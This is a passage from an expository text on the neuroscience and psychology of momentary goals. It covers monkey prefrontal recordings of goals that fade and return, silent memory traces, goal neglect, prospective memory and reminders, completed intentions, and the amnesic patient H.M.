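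Discarded information also seems to outlive the trial. Fulvio and Postle cite a study by Barbosa and colleagues in which a magnetic pulse to the prefrontal cortex between trials made people's next answer depend more on the previous trial. Something from that trial must still have been available, although the result doesn't show whether it would have lasted another ten seconds or another day.

To separate a fading trace from a lasting one, an experiment would have to vary the time since an item was last active independently of the change in context. Whether a pulse or a flash can recover the item depends on elapsed time in the fading account, and on how well the present context matches the original one in the episodic account. One group of trials could have a short wait and an abrupt change of context, such as a new task or a new setting. Another could have a wait of more than a minute, filled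 with something demanding enough to prevent refreshing, and then a return to the original context before the pulse. Facilitation would be gone by then, and augmentation with a time constant of 20 seconds would be down to 5 per cent. If the pulse revealed the item after the long wait but not after the abrupt change, the trace would be a lasting one. The opposite result would favour a fading trace. Success in both conditions would suggest that the brain uses both kinds, which Beukers and colleagues allow. None of the experiments so far has crossed the two factors.

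If the brain does store unattended items silently, that counts against the medium line, because synapses would be serving a need of only a few seconds. If the traces also turn out to last, that counts against the duration line too. The role line has better support, because what people needed next changed what researchers could decode. However, the colour experiment suggests that discarded and unattended items may differ only in degree.

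## Monkeys that drop a goal between trials and take it up again

People in the cueing experiments held in mind faces and tilts that they would later have to judge. Watanabe, Kadohisa and colleagues (2023), in *Cycles of goal silencing and reactivation underlie complex problem-solving in primate*, studied something nearer to a goal. Their monkeys had to find out which place on a screen would earn them food, then return to it several times after a pause.

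### Finding a place and returning to it

The monkey sat at a touchscreen that showed five small shapes around a central point. To begin a trial, it held down a key and looked at the point. After 1.2 to 2 seconds the point changed colour, and the monkey let go of the key and touched one of the shapes. In a one-target problem, the monkey got a drop of soft food for touching only one of the five places. It tried places until it found the right one, which ended the first cycle. The shapes then disappeared for at least 3.3 seconds. In each of the next three cycles the same place was correct, so a monkey that remembered the place needed only one touch. After the fourth cycle the shapes changed from squares to circles, or the reverse, and the monkey had to start searching again.

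In two-target problems, two places each gave a reward once per cycle, and the monkey could touch them in either order. Two monkeys worked through about 150 problems in a session. With one target, they were close to perfect from the second cycle on. With two targets, they finished in the minimum two touches in 67 per cent of second cycles and 85 per cent of fourth cycles.

The rewarded place is a momentary goal. A monkey that makes no mistakes can finish a one-target problem in about half a minute, and after that the place is no longer useful to it. In the later cycles nothing on the screen marks the place, so the monkey has to remember it. The recordings can show only whether neurons carry information about the place, not how much the monkey wants food, which presumably did not vary from trial to trial.

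### A code that fades and returns

Watanabe and colleagues recorded from 498 neurons in the prefrontal cortex and 569 in the parietal cortex. For each neuron, they measured how much of the trial-to-trial variation in its firing depended on the place the monkey chose. A neuron that fires 20 pulses per second when the monkey picks the top place and 5 otherwise scores high, while one whose firing is unrelated to the place scores about zero.

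When the monkey touched a place and saw whether it was right, the neurons carried much more information about the place in the search cycle than in later cycles, as expected if they were helping the monkey learn it. The information faded soon after the reward and was weak between cycles. It rose sharply when the monkey began the first trial of the next cycle, although no cue had told the monkey where to go, and declined again by about half a second into the wait. The neurons showed no such peak in the search cycle, although the wait was the same. The upper part of the parietal cortex showed little of this pattern, so the parietal results that follow come from 252 neurons in the lower part.

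The prefrontal peak was highest in the second cycle and fell in each cycle after that. Watanabe and colleagues think the monkeys relied less on prefrontal cortex as they repeated the same choice.

The pause between cycles is too long for facilitation, the fastest synaptic mechanism. With a time constant of one second, facilitation would have less than 4 per cent of its strength left after 3.3 seconds. Augmentation would have 72 per cent left with a time constant of 10 seconds and 85 per cent with one of 20, so it could preserve the memory of the place until the next cycle if it behaves in monkeys as the theory assumes.

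### Comparing the code at different moments

If neurons encode a place both before and after a pause, their firing may have encoded it throughout the pause too. One way to check is *cross-temporal decoding*, in which researchers train a classifier on activity from one moment and test it on activity from another. Suppose there are four neurons and two places, with the following average firing rates.

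| Moment and goal | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the reward, left | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| At the reward, right | 1 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Next trial, left | 5 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Next trial, right | 5 | 5 | 1 | 9 |

The classifier uses the training trials to make a template for each place, correlates a new trial with each template and picks the better match. A classifier trained on the first two rows easily distinguishes left from right at the reward. On the next trial, however, the "left" pattern has a correlation of zero with both templates, so the classifier performs at chance. A classifier trained on the last two rows does perfectly on that trial, so the neurons carry the place at both moments, but in different patterns. If the code had only weakened, so that "left" on the next trial was 6, 4, 5, 5, its correlation with the old "left" template would still be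 1, and the old classifier would work, at least without noise.

Watanabe and colleagues trained a classifier on all their neurons to identify which of five places the monkey was remembering, so chance was 20 per cent. The classifier could identify the place at the end of the first cycle and at the start of the second, but training it at one of these moments did not help at the other. The same was true between the second and third cycles. Training at the start of the second cycle did help at the start of the third. The neurons seem to have returned to much the same pattern each time the monkey recalled the place, and this pattern differed from the one present when the monkey first registered it.

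The main evidence that the goal was no longer held in neural firing is how weak the information about it was during the pause. The change of pattern is weaker evidence, because some of the first pattern may have reflected the position of the monkey's hand and eyes rather than the goal. At the reward, the monkey had its hand on the right place and was usually looking at it. At the start of the next trial, its hand was on the key and its eyes were on the central point.

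The researchers also combined neurons from different sessions into one artificial population. If the neurons had briefly reactivated the memory of the place during the pause on each trial, but at a different moment each time, the combined data would show only a faint trace. This is a realistic worry because On and Off states occur in single trials.

### Sustained firing in the same neurons

Watanabe and colleagues trained a third monkey on two tasks to find out whether these neurons could hold a place continuously. In the search task with a single target, the monkey chose by moving its eyes. In the delayed-response task from the earlier recordings, it looked at the place where a square had flashed, here after a delay of 1.5 to 4 seconds. They recorded 180 prefrontal neurons during both tasks.

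This monkey needed 3.5 trials on average to find the target, compared with 3 for an animal that never retried a failed place. In the later cycles it needed between 1.1 and 1.2 trials. As in the other monkeys, the code for the place faded before the end of a trial and returned on the next. In the delayed-response task, the information the same neurons carried about the place rose when the square appeared, stayed above zero throughout the delay and rose again when the monkey moved its eyes.

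The researchers then trained a classifier on the delayed-response task and tested it on the search task. In the later cycles, it could identify the goal from about a quarter of a second before the wait began until the wait ended. It did less well in the search cycle, when the monkey was still preparing an eye movement but had no remembered goal, so the shared pattern probably reflects the goal and not only the movement. When a monkey recalls a goal, its prefrontal neurons behave somewhat as they do when a cue has just shown it the goal.

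The same neurons apparently lost a goal between trials and held it steadily once it had returned, so silent storage and persistent firing need not occur in separate groups of cells. But the wait lasted two seconds or less, so the experiment does not show how long the recalled goal could have stayed active.

### Two goals at once

In problems with two targets, the monkey had to keep one goal for later while it pursued the other. For this analysis, Watanabe and colleagues used only cycles that the monkey finished in two touches. In both the prefrontal and the parietal cortex, the place that the monkey was about to touch had the strongest code. In the prefrontal cortex, but not in the parietal cortex, information about the second target also built up gradually while the monkey was still dealing with the first. Prefrontal neurons also carried a short-lived trace of the first target at the start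 of the second trial, while parietal neurons carried little besides the present goal.

The second target had one activity pattern while it was waiting and another once it was the current goal, and a classifier trained on one could not decode the other. Watanabe and colleagues compare this with the premotor cortex, where neurons can encode a planned movement in their firing without driving the muscles. The code for the first target was weaker than the code for the only target in a one-target problem, as if the second target were taking up some of the capacity. The sharp peak at the start of later cycles was also missing.

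Monkeys may not always store goals silently when they are not using them. From the first reward until the monkey let go of the key to touch the second target, the prefrontal code for the second target stayed in a single stable pattern. The prefrontal neurons therefore held the next goal in their firing across the gap of about 1.5 seconds between the two trials. In a one-target problem, the rewarded place was also the monkey's next goal, yet its code faded during the pause between cycles. That pause was more than twice as long, and the shapes were off the screen throughout, whereas within a cycle they stayed on. Either difference could explain why the firing lasted in only one case, and the experiment did not vary them separately.

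### What could hold the goal during the pause

Watanabe and colleagues say that another area, possibly the medial temporal lobe, may have kept the goal active and returned it to the frontal and parietal neurons. This fits the episodic-memory account, in which the monkey retrieves the last rewarded place when the new trial begins. On that account, the monkey would have to rely on recency to avoid old answers. In a run of 71 one-target problems, each of the five places will have been right about 14 times, and the shapes only alternate between squares and circles, so they cannot distinguish the present problem from the one before last.

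They also say that it is hard in principle to tell a silent code from one too weak to detect. Procyk and Goldman-Rakic saw the same disappearance between trials in a similar task in 2006. They argued that going back to a known place demands so little working memory that delay activity is strongly reduced. Watanabe and colleagues answer that the code returns in a form resembling the one in the delayed-response task, which suggests that the brain reactivates a stored signal. But a weak code that strengthens when needed would also return, so their answer does not rule out reduced activity.

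A second task makes it harder for a monkey to keep a goal in memory than a quiet pause does. In *Neural mechanisms of dual-task interference and cognitive capacity limitation in prefrontal cortex*, Watanabe and Funahashi had two monkeys remember where a square had flashed while watching one of three rings for a colour change. The monkeys released a lever when the ring changed, then looked at the remembered place. As the attention task became harder, prefrontal neurons encoded the remembered place less strongly and the monkeys made more memory errors. An easy version of the attention task left this encoding almost intact. Of 61 neurons that responded selectively to the remembered place, 43 also responded selectively to the place the monkey had to watch, so the two tasks competed for many of the same cells. After the monkey finished the attention task, the encoding of the remembered place rose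 to about its level in the memory task alone.

This resembles the cook's errand when the phone rings. The place code never vanished completely, so the result is less clear-cut than summaries suggest. Watanabe and Funahashi conclude that it would be premature to say prefrontal firing does not maintain the memory, and they think several forms of storage probably work together. The effect on behaviour also varies between animals. In a similar experiment reported in *Reversed functional gradient in primate prefrontal cortex*, one monkey's memory was significantly worse under the hardest attention condition, while the other showed no significant loss.

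### Traces that nobody needs

Barbosa and Stein (2020) found a memory trace that came back although it was useless. The return of a goal when a monkey needs it therefore does not by itself show that the brain stored it for that purpose. They used the delayed-response task with a 3-second delay and a 3.1-second gap before the next square. Monkeys' answers shifted slightly towards the place remembered on the previous trial if it was close to the new one, and slightly away from it if it was far off. This shift is called *serial bias*, and people show it too.

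In the middle of the gap between trials, a classifier could not decode the previous trial's place from the firing of prefrontal neurons, but just before the next square appeared, it could. When the signal for that place returned more strongly, the monkeys' next answers were more biased. To study the middle of the gap, Barbosa and Stein looked at pairs of neurons that preferred similar places and seemed to excite one another. After a trial with a place they preferred, these neurons fired within 20 milliseconds of each other more often than after other trials, even though their firing rates no longer differed. The effect was stronger when the pair had fired more in the preceding delay. Barbosa and Stein take this as a sign that synapses had changed, though synchrony can also come from input that both cells share. Because the classifier used only one to six neurons at a time, its failure in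 the middle of the gap is not strong evidence that the firing carried no information about the place.

Barbosa and Stein gave ten people a brief magnetic pulse between trials, then repeated the experiment with ten more. A pulse over the prefrontal cortex changed the bias, and a pulse at the top of the head did not. Rose and colleagues had found that a pulse could revive only an item that people still needed, but here it affected one they no longer needed. Barbosa and Stein suggest that both kinds of item leave a trace, and that the trace of an unneeded item may have decayed further by the time of the pulse. If so, the return of a goal code depends partly on how recently the neurons were active.

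*History bias and its perturbation of the stimulus representation* adds a case in which a trace affected behaviour while it was undetectable. Monkeys judged which of two shapes had appeared farther from a central point. The last distance in one trial biased their judgement of the first distance in the next. In the prefrontal recordings, the old distance influenced the code for the new one most strongly early in the presentation, before the researchers could decode the old distance again. Such a trace would count as occurrent on the engagement test.

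Watanabe and colleagues point out that the revived place was useful in their task, because the monkey went there. This is a real difference, but they did not disturb the neurons, so the evidence that the revived code guided the choice comes from its timing and the monkeys' accuracy.

### The place and the rules

Over long training, the monkeys had learned that a place rewarded in one cycle would be rewarded in the next, that in a two-target problem the same place would not be rewarded twice within a cycle, and that when the shapes changed, the places they had found no longer counted. They also had to remember the right place for the length of a problem, and whether there were one or two targets for the length of a block. The other rules held every day. The results about fading and returning codes concern only the place. They don't show whether firing ever encoded the rules, or whether it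 ever stopped encoding them.

In an earlier experiment, the target could change from trial to trial. In *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex*, Stokes, Kusunoki and colleagues (2013) showed two monkeys one of three cue pictures on each trial. The monkeys had learned in earlier sessions which of three other pictures was the target for each cue. After the cue came up to three wrong pictures and then the target, and the monkey looked towards the side of the screen where the target had appeared.

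The cue set off a rapid series of activity patterns among the 627 recorded prefrontal neurons. A classifier trained on activity from 100 to 150 milliseconds after the cue failed after 200 milliseconds. By 400 milliseconds the pattern had become stable, and average firing had fallen back to about its starting level. A classifier could still identify the rule in force from this low-activity state, so "silent" is too strong a word for it. The state did not resemble the response to the cue or the response to the target, so it was apparently neither a replay of the instruction nor an image of what to look for.

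On some trials the researchers showed a neutral picture that was never a target. The picture was the same under every rule, but the neurons responded to it differently depending on the rule. Stokes and colleagues suggest that the cue had temporarily altered the network so that it would process the next picture as the task required. When a possible target appeared, the neurons' activity reflected its appearance from about 90 milliseconds and whether it was the target from about 140. The researchers favour altered synapses as the explanation, though changes in the cells' voltage or in the timing of their firing might have the same effect. The signal for the rule also weakened with each wrong picture, and by the third delay it was no longer clearly above chance (*P* = 0.056), although the monkeys still needed the rule.

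This task also involves two stores at different timescales. The link between each cue and its target lasted for many sessions and must have depended on lasting changes. The cue only selected which link applied for the next few seconds. The low-activity state kept this selection, somewhat as a facilitated group of neurons in the synaptic theory marks an item learned long before.

### Rules that people know and do not follow

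A person can also remember a goal but fail to act on it. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, used the term *goal neglect* for cases where people disregard a task requirement they have understood. Duncan (1995), in *Attention, intelligence and the frontal lobes*, described it as characteristic of people with frontal lobe damage. Such patients can also have trouble dividing their time between tasks. Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, gave three people with prefrontal injuries 15 to 30 minutes to do several fairly simple, open-ended tasks. All three had scored well on tests of language and intelligence, but they had severe trouble with these tasks, typically spending too long on one.

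Healthy people neglect rules too when there are enough of them. In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (2012), Duncan, Schramm and colleagues taught 88 adults two computer tasks with five rules each. Before starting, participants had to say correctly how they would respond in each situation, and the researchers corrected them until they could. During the tasks, a new display appeared roughly every two seconds. The researchers counted a rule as neglected if the person got fewer than a quarter of its trials right, which happened in 28 per cent of the 880 cases. In 65 per cent of the neglected cases, the person could still state the rule correctly afterwards.

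People who scored higher on a test of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, tended to follow the rules more often (a correlation of 0.57). Excluding the rules they could not recall did not change the correlation. The measure is crude, however, because some rules were harder to apply than others, with neglect rates from 19 to 42 per cent, and a person who could not apply a rule within two seconds would count as neglecting it.

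Earlier work by the same group makes it harder to explain neglect by speed. People neglected a rule more often when the instructions had included more rules, even if they knew that the extra rules would not come up in that block. The limit therefore seems to depend on how much a person has to set up from the instructions rather than on what each trial demands. Duncan and colleagues think that people turn instructions into a mental program for the task, and that a rule can be left out of the program even though the person can still recall it. The program would have to last a whole session, which is longer than a facilitated synapse could hold it unaided. With practice it may need less deliberate control, since deliberate and automatic control are ends of a continuum according to Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014) in *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior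 Change*.

None of these experiments tests whether goal neglect happens when a dormant goal fails to reactivate, as it would if the monkey's place code did not return. The monkeys were nearly always right, and nobody recorded from the neurons of people who neglected a rule. The neglected rule does resemble the shopper's want for cheese in Goldman's example.

If the monkeys' firing really stopped representing the place between cycles, that counts against the medium line, because the goal was needed for only half a minute. Goal neglect gives some support to the role line, since a person can remember a rule without acting on it. But the waiting target in the prefrontal firing and the pull of the previous trial suggest that goals and memories out of use are not always idle.

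## Intentions that people carry through other activities

The monkeys remembered a rewarded place through pauses of a few seconds, with nothing else to do. People often keep an intention for hours while they work, cook or talk to someone. They decide at breakfast to take a pill in the evening, or plan to give a colleague a message when they next meet. Psychologists call the ability to remember to act later *prospective memory*. *The benefits of mind wandering on a naturalistic prospective memory task* (Girardeau, Ledru and colleagues, 2023) divides it into remembering what to do (buy bread) and when to do it (on the way home). A man who stands in the bakery and can't think what he came for has forgotten what to do. If he walks past the bakery and remembers the bread at his front door, he still knows what to do but didn't remember it at the right time.

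### A rare cue in the middle of other work

Most laboratory studies use a method that Einstein and McDaniel introduced in 1990. Participants do an *ongoing task*, usually *lexical decision*, in which they judge as quickly as they can whether a string of letters is a word. They also have an intention to carry out during the task, such as pressing the Q key if the word "corn" appears. They complete a questionnaire or puzzle between receiving this instruction and starting the task. The cue is rare (perhaps four trials in 80), and nobody reminds them of the intention.

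This intention is *event-based* because its cue is "corn". A *time-based* intention falls due at a certain time, such as taking a pizza out of the oven after 15 minutes. People are typically less accurate at time-based tasks, although *Poorer event-based compared to time-based prospective memory* reports the opposite in a simulation of household chores.

A person forms an intention, keeps it while doing something else, retrieves it when the occasion comes, and completes it. Experimenters can vary how people form the intention, time their responses while they keep it, and count how often they act on the cue. They can also show the cue again after the intention has ended, to see whether it still has an effect.

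### Watching for the cue or leaving it to memory

On one account, people keep watching for the cue until it appears, which takes attention from whatever else they are doing. Smith (2003), in *The Cost of Remembering to Remember in Event-Based Prospective Memory*, found that people with an intention to carry out were slower at the ongoing task, even on trials without a cue. Cohen (2008), in *Number of cues influences the cost of remembering to remember*, showed that the amount of slowing depends on how many cues people have to remember.

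In an experiment in *Controlling Intentions* (Bugg and Scullin, 2013), students who intended to press Q if they saw either of two words took 725 milliseconds per lexical decision in a block where neither word appeared. Students who had formed the same intention but learned just before the block that it was cancelled took 663 milliseconds. Holding the intention therefore slowed decisions by about 9 per cent.

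People may slow down on purpose rather than because they are searching for the cue. Heathcote and colleagues have proposed that people delay their answers to give themselves time to notice a cue before they press the usual key. Suppose someone needs 600 milliseconds to recognise "corn" as a word and 680 to recognise it as the cue. She will miss the cue if she answers at 620 but catch it if she waits until 700. On either explanation, the intention affects what she does on trials unrelated to it.

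On the other account, the intention stays in long-term memory until the cue brings it back, so people need not watch for the cue. Scullin, Einstein and McDaniel tested this in 2009. People rated images and pressed Q if a target word appeared. The experimenters then told them that this intention was either finished or suspended until later, and gave them a lexical decision task in which they were not to carry it out. People whose intention was suspended responded more slowly to the old target words than to matched words, while people whose intention was finished did not. The suspended group had no reason to look for the targets, so their slowing suggests that the words brought the intention to mind.

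McDaniel and Einstein had combined the two accounts in *Strategic and Automatic Processes in Prospective Memory Retrieval* (2000). On their *multiprocess* view, people monitor when they have to and otherwise rely on the cue to bring the intention to mind. Which they do depends largely on whether the ongoing task already directs attention to the cue. Ball (2020), in *Boundary Conditions on Delayed Responding Theories of PM*, gives the example of lexical decision, in which people judge whether a string of letters is a word. The word "sister" is a *focal* cue in this task because people have to read each word anyway. Any word beginning with S is a *nonfocal* cue because people can make the judgment without attending to the first letter. People almost always detect focal cues more often than nonfocal ones, and they usually do the ongoing task faster or more accurately when the cue is focal. Einstein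 and colleagues found further support for the combined view in *Multiple processes in prospective memory retrieval* (2005), including direct evidence that cues can trigger retrieval without monitoring.

The combined view does not predict every result. Bugg and Scullin's two target words were focal and stood out because of their coloured background, yet students who expected them were still slower. People may monitor when they don't need to, at least in an experiment where they expect the cue within minutes.

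### What the brain does in the interval

In *Prestimulus functional connectivity reflects attention orientation in a prospective memory task*, Vicentin, Cona and colleagues (2025) measured the magnetic fields produced by brain activity in 21 people doing lexical decision, which means judging whether strings of letters are words. In one condition, people also had to notice any string containing the syllable "pra", which requires monitoring. In another, they had to remember a different button for each of three underlined colour words, which relies more on memory. In the second before each string appeared, the activity of the dorsal attention network, a set of regions that directs attention outwards, was more closely coordinated with other networks in the first condition. In the second condition, the closer coordination involved a different attention network, which responds to salient events,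 and regions active when people attend to their own thoughts. The conditions differed both in the number of intentions and in how easy the cues were to see, so it is unclear which difference explains the results.

Performance also differs between noticing a cue and recalling what to do. In *Differential contributions of working memory and inhibitory control to prospective memory*, Alnajashi (2026) gave 84 adults two tasks. In one, the cue was hard to notice. In the other, the cue was obvious, but people had to recall and apply a rule. People who could repeat longer lists of digits backwards, a test of working memory, noticed more of the hard cues but were no better at applying the rule. This fits the idea that people use working memory to look out for a cue and long-term memory to store what they have to do when it comes.

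Vicentin, Buzzi Reschini and colleagues (2026) used a more lifelike task in *Decoding the neural dynamics of everyday prospective remembering*. They recorded EEG while 27 people watched excerpts from *The Simpsons Movie* and imagined they had a meal in the oven. In one ten-minute block, people adjusted the temperature whenever a red circle appeared. In another, they checked the oven every two minutes and could call up a clock for two seconds at a time. In a third, they just watched the film.

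A statistical model sorted the recordings into six recurring patterns of activity, each lasting about a tenth of a second. One pattern, involving the regions that direct attention outwards, took up 39.6 per cent of the time when people had to keep track of the minutes, 33.2 per cent when they were waiting for the circle and 30.3 per cent when they were only watching. The last two figures did not differ reliably, so keeping an intention tied to a conspicuous event had no clear effect on this pattern. People found the circle on 96 per cent of occasions and acted at the right time on 72 per cent.

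Vicentin and colleagues link another pattern to retrieving the intention, because it came back only about once a second and involved regions active in memory. This link is less convincing, because the pattern took up about 4 per cent of the time in all three blocks, including the one with no intention to retrieve, and the circle appeared only five times in ten minutes. The evidence is firmer that people monitor more when no event will remind them.

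### Easier access to what one means to do

An intention may differ from other memories even when people aren't thinking about it. Goschke and Kuhl (1993), in *Representation of Intentions*, had people memorise two short texts describing simple activities, such as setting a table, and then told them which activity they would later carry out. Before doing it, people recognised words from that text faster than words from the other one. This *intention superiority effect* remained when the experimenters prevented people from rehearsing the chosen text, and when people expected to have to recall both. It disappeared when people were only going to watch someone else do the activity. Goschke and Kuhl concluded that intentions are more active than other contents of long-term memory, but not active enough to come to mind.

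Marsh and colleagues found the same advantage with lexical decision in 1998. Marsh, Hicks and Bryan (1999) then showed in *The Activation of Unrelated and Canceled Intentions* that a list of unrelated errands has it too, so it does not require a single coherent activity.

The reason for the advantage is less certain. Freeman and Ellis (2003), in *The representation of delayed intentions*, explored whether it comes from preparing to act rather than from any special status of intentions. Goschke and Kuhl's comparison with watching cannot rule this out, since a spectator has no movements to prepare. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, also propose no special store. In their model, a goal is an ordinary memory with a level of activation. It competes with what remains of older goals, and associated cues can raise its activation.

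The effect may also depend on how soon a person has to act. *Spontaneous Activation of Event Details in Episodic Future Simulation* cites an earlier finding that intentions for the distant future do not show it. A person presumably still has an intention for next month, so having an intention cannot consist in heightened activation. Without that activation, an intention is close to one of Goldman's standing wants, which lead to action only by producing an occurrent want.

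### A plan that needs no practice

Gollwitzer (1993), in *Goal Achievement*, studied a way of forming intentions that makes a cue more likely to prompt the intended action. A *goal intention* has the form "I intend to achieve x". An *implementation intention* adds a plan for when to act: "If I encounter situation z, I will do y." Someone who wants to exercise more might decide that when she gets off the bus, she will walk home through the park. Such a plan makes the situation it names easier to access in memory.

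Gollwitzer and Brandstatter (1997), in *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit*, found that people completed difficult projects about three times as often if they had planned when and where to act. That comparison was correlational, so the planners may just have been more motivated. In a second study, the researchers gave everyone the same difficult goal and asked half of them to make a plan, and the planners again did better.

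One sentence thus seems to have some of the effect of repetition. Martiny-Huenger, Martiny and colleagues (2017) suggest in *From conscious thought to automatic action* that thinking of the situation and then of the action partly re-creates the brain activity that would go with seeing the one and doing the other. In their account, the two patterns overlap in time and become linked, so meeting the real situation partly reactivates the action. This resembles the Hebbian rule, except that both patterns come from imagination. The link is not a mere reflex, because in experiments by Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer, the effect of a plan depended on whether the goal it served was active.

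If the link rests in long-term memory, amnesia should disrupt it. People with damage to the hippocampus form few new memories of events, so they should lose a new intention once something distracts them, unless a verbal plan can create the link another way. Direct tests of this seem to be scarce, and more of the evidence from patients concerns prefrontal damage. *The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory* compared event-based and time-based tasks in people with brain lesions, and damage near the right frontal pole was associated with poor performance on the time-based tasks. This fits the EEG result that keeping track of time takes more monitoring, but it doesn't show where the brain stores the content of the intention.

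### Handing the intention to a reminder

People can also keep an intention in a calendar or on a phone, which psychologists call *offloading*. Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, asked whether people who do this stop keeping the intention in their heads.

The 320 students in the study learned pairs of words such as "dune–manor". Their intention was to press the spacebar when they saw the first word of a pair during a lexical decision task, then type the second word. In the first session, two of the three groups had the pairs on the screen when they needed them. In the second session, the researchers told one of these groups that the reminders were certain to appear and the other that there was a 50 per cent chance. The task stopped four times before any target could appear so that the students could report what they were thinking about.

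In the first session, reminders made no reliable difference to how often students thought about the intention. In the second, students without reminders thought about it on roughly 40 per cent of occasions, and students who were certain of getting them on about 15 per cent. Students with a 50 per cent chance of getting reminders fell in between. People apparently had to see the reminders work before they thought about the intention less often.

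The researchers then withheld the reminders from half of the students who expected them. Those who had been certain of getting them typed the right word for 15 per cent of targets, compared with 29 per cent for students who had never had any. The Bayes factor for this difference was only 2.78, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the change in thoughts.

Dupre and Ball speculate that people replace the original intention with an intention to look at the reminder, which may persist in an activity-silent state. But they did not record brain activity, and a person can hold an intention in long-term memory without thinking about it. The students may also have learned the pairs less well because they expected help.

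Thinking about an intention does seem to help when no reminder will come. Girardeau and colleagues had 60 people learn 24 intentions and then carry them out on a walk through a virtual city. Those whose minds wandered more did better. People who had more spontaneous thoughts about the past better remembered what to do, and those who had more about the future better remembered when to do it. An intention may stay inactive for most of the interval, come to mind now and then, and be strengthened in memory each time.

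### When the intention is over

An intention sometimes keeps influencing behaviour after it has been carried out. Möschl, Fischer and colleagues (2020), in *Aftereffects and Deactivation of Completed Prospective Memory Intentions*, reviewed 36 studies and found evidence for two opposite effects. In studies like those of Marsh and colleagues, people usually stopped recognising words from a completed activity faster than neutral words, and sometimes recognised them more slowly. This suggests that people inhibit an intention once they have carried it out. In other studies, the old cue still slowed people down, and some of them repeated the finished intention, which outside the laboratory could mean taking a second dose of medicine.

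Bugg and Scullin studied when people mistakenly act on an intention after being told it is finished. Students formed the intention to press Q whenever either of two words appeared. Some then saw those words four times, and others never saw them. All of them then received an emphatic instruction that the task was finished and that they should not perform it again. The words then appeared ten times among 260 lexical decisions. In a second experiment, one group learned that the intention was cancelled before they had a chance to act on it. In a third, only one of the two words appeared while the intention was in force.

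| What had happened before the old words returned | Students who pressed Q by mistake |
|---|---|
| Had acted on both words | 0% in both experiments |
| Had never met either word | 56% and 46% |
| Intention cancelled before use | 40% |
| Had acted on one word, then met that word first | 10% |
| Had acted on one word, then met the other first | 35% |

People found it easier to stop responding if they had already carried out the task. Bugg and Scullin consider Zeigarnik's old idea that an unfinished task leaves a tension, which completing it relieves. Their third experiment counts against this, because everyone in it had carried out the task, yet many still pressed Q for the word they hadn't met. Carrying out the task seems to switch off mainly the link between a particular cue and the action, although the difference between 10 and 35 per cent just missed significance (*P* = 0.06). Bugg and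 Scullin suggest that performing an action leaves memories of having done it, and that the brain can attach a stop signal to these memories.

Repetition can also have the opposite effect. Pink and Dodson found that people who had performed an intention ten times mistakenly performed it again more often when their attention was divided, while people who had performed it once did not. Forming the intention as an if–then plan also makes these errors more frequent. The link between cue and action that helps a person act on time may therefore also make her repeat the action when it is no longer needed.

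Marsh and colleagues found in 1999 that cancelling an intention inhibited it just as completing it did, which seems to contradict Bugg and Scullin's 40 per cent. But Marsh and colleagues tested how quickly people recognised words describing the intended actions, while Bugg and Scullin tested whether the cue still triggered the response. The general idea of an action could fade while its link to a cue survives. Möschl and colleagues add that slow recognition need not mean inhibition, since a word that brings back a finished intention could slow people by distracting them. They conclude that deactivation is a matter of degree. Most of the studies had only 9 to 40 people per condition, and estimates of how often the errors occur vary widely.

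### An intention kept for a day

Suppose a man decides one morning to phone the dentist the next morning, makes the call and then gives it no further thought. His goal is momentary, but it has to last through a day's work and a night's sleep. In the synaptic theory, augmentation has a time constant of up to about 20 seconds, so after ten minutes the fraction left would be e^(−30), or less than a trillionth. Even the short-term potentiation that lasted six hours in one experiment is much too brief. If nothing refreshes the intention, it must depend on a change that lasts at least a day, as the man's memory of what he had for dinner does.

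Occasional reminders to himself don't solve the problem, because although each could renew a fading trace, he would need one every minute or so, even while he slept. More likely, something lasting forms on the first morning, and *consolidation*, the process that makes a new memory stable, acts on it as it does on other memories. This is inferred from the delays involved, since nobody has followed the trace of such an intention for a day. Most experiments on intentions fit into one session.

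Drawing the line by how long the goal is in force, instead of how long its trace lasts, doesn't help much. A one-day limit would separate this call from one planned for next week, although the man forms, keeps and drops both intentions in the same way. The trace may also outlast the goal. Studies that followed finished intentions for three to ten minutes found that their effects did not simply decay with time, but weakened as people met the old cues again and responded to them differently. An intention of this kind seems to end because of what a person does, and nothing so far suggests that it has a fixed lifetime.

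There is also no obvious gap between intentions for one occasion and lasting ones. In *From episodic to habitual prospective memory*, 22 students responded to the same German word, "Hund" (dog), ten times in each of four blocks. Their brain responses gave evidence of a linear transition from a one-off intention towards a habitual one. Four blocks are much shorter than the years someone might keep a goal, but if the change is gradual even at the start, any cut-off between the two would be arbitrary.

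An intention kept for a day is evidence against the duration line, because it is a momentary goal that almost certainly depends on a lasting trace. The role line better fits the difference between resting and retrieved intentions, but monitoring costs and the intention superiority effect show that an intention kept for later can already affect what a person does now.

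## Fast learning in the hippocampus and slow learning in neocortex

The man who means to phone the dentist needs a memory that forms at once and lasts overnight. Much of what researchers know about where the brain forms such memories comes from a patient known as H.M. In September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville treated H.M.'s severe epilepsy by removing the inner parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus on each side. The seizures became less disabling, but H.M. formed almost no new memories of events for the rest of his life.

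### What H.M. lost and kept

Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, described H.M. and nine other patients. At an examination in April 1955, H.M. gave the date as March 1953. He had been talking to a doctor just before he came into the room, but denied that anyone had spoken to him. His IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation, but he scored 67 on a memory scale, where the average on both tests is 100. He could not learn to pair unrelated words even with repeated practice, and once he had turned to a new test he could not recall the previous one.

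H.M. could still follow a conversation, and his short-term memory was intact. He had lost some memories from the three years before the operation, but his earlier ones seemed normal. *Developing the Concept of Working Memory* describes the opposite pattern in some patients with damage to the left hemisphere, who could repeat only about two digits yet still transferred new information into long-term memory. Brief and lasting storage therefore seem to depend on partly different tissue. However, *Short-term retention of relational memory in amnesia revisited* reports that damage to the hippocampus can also impair the ability to remember, even for a few seconds, how items relate.

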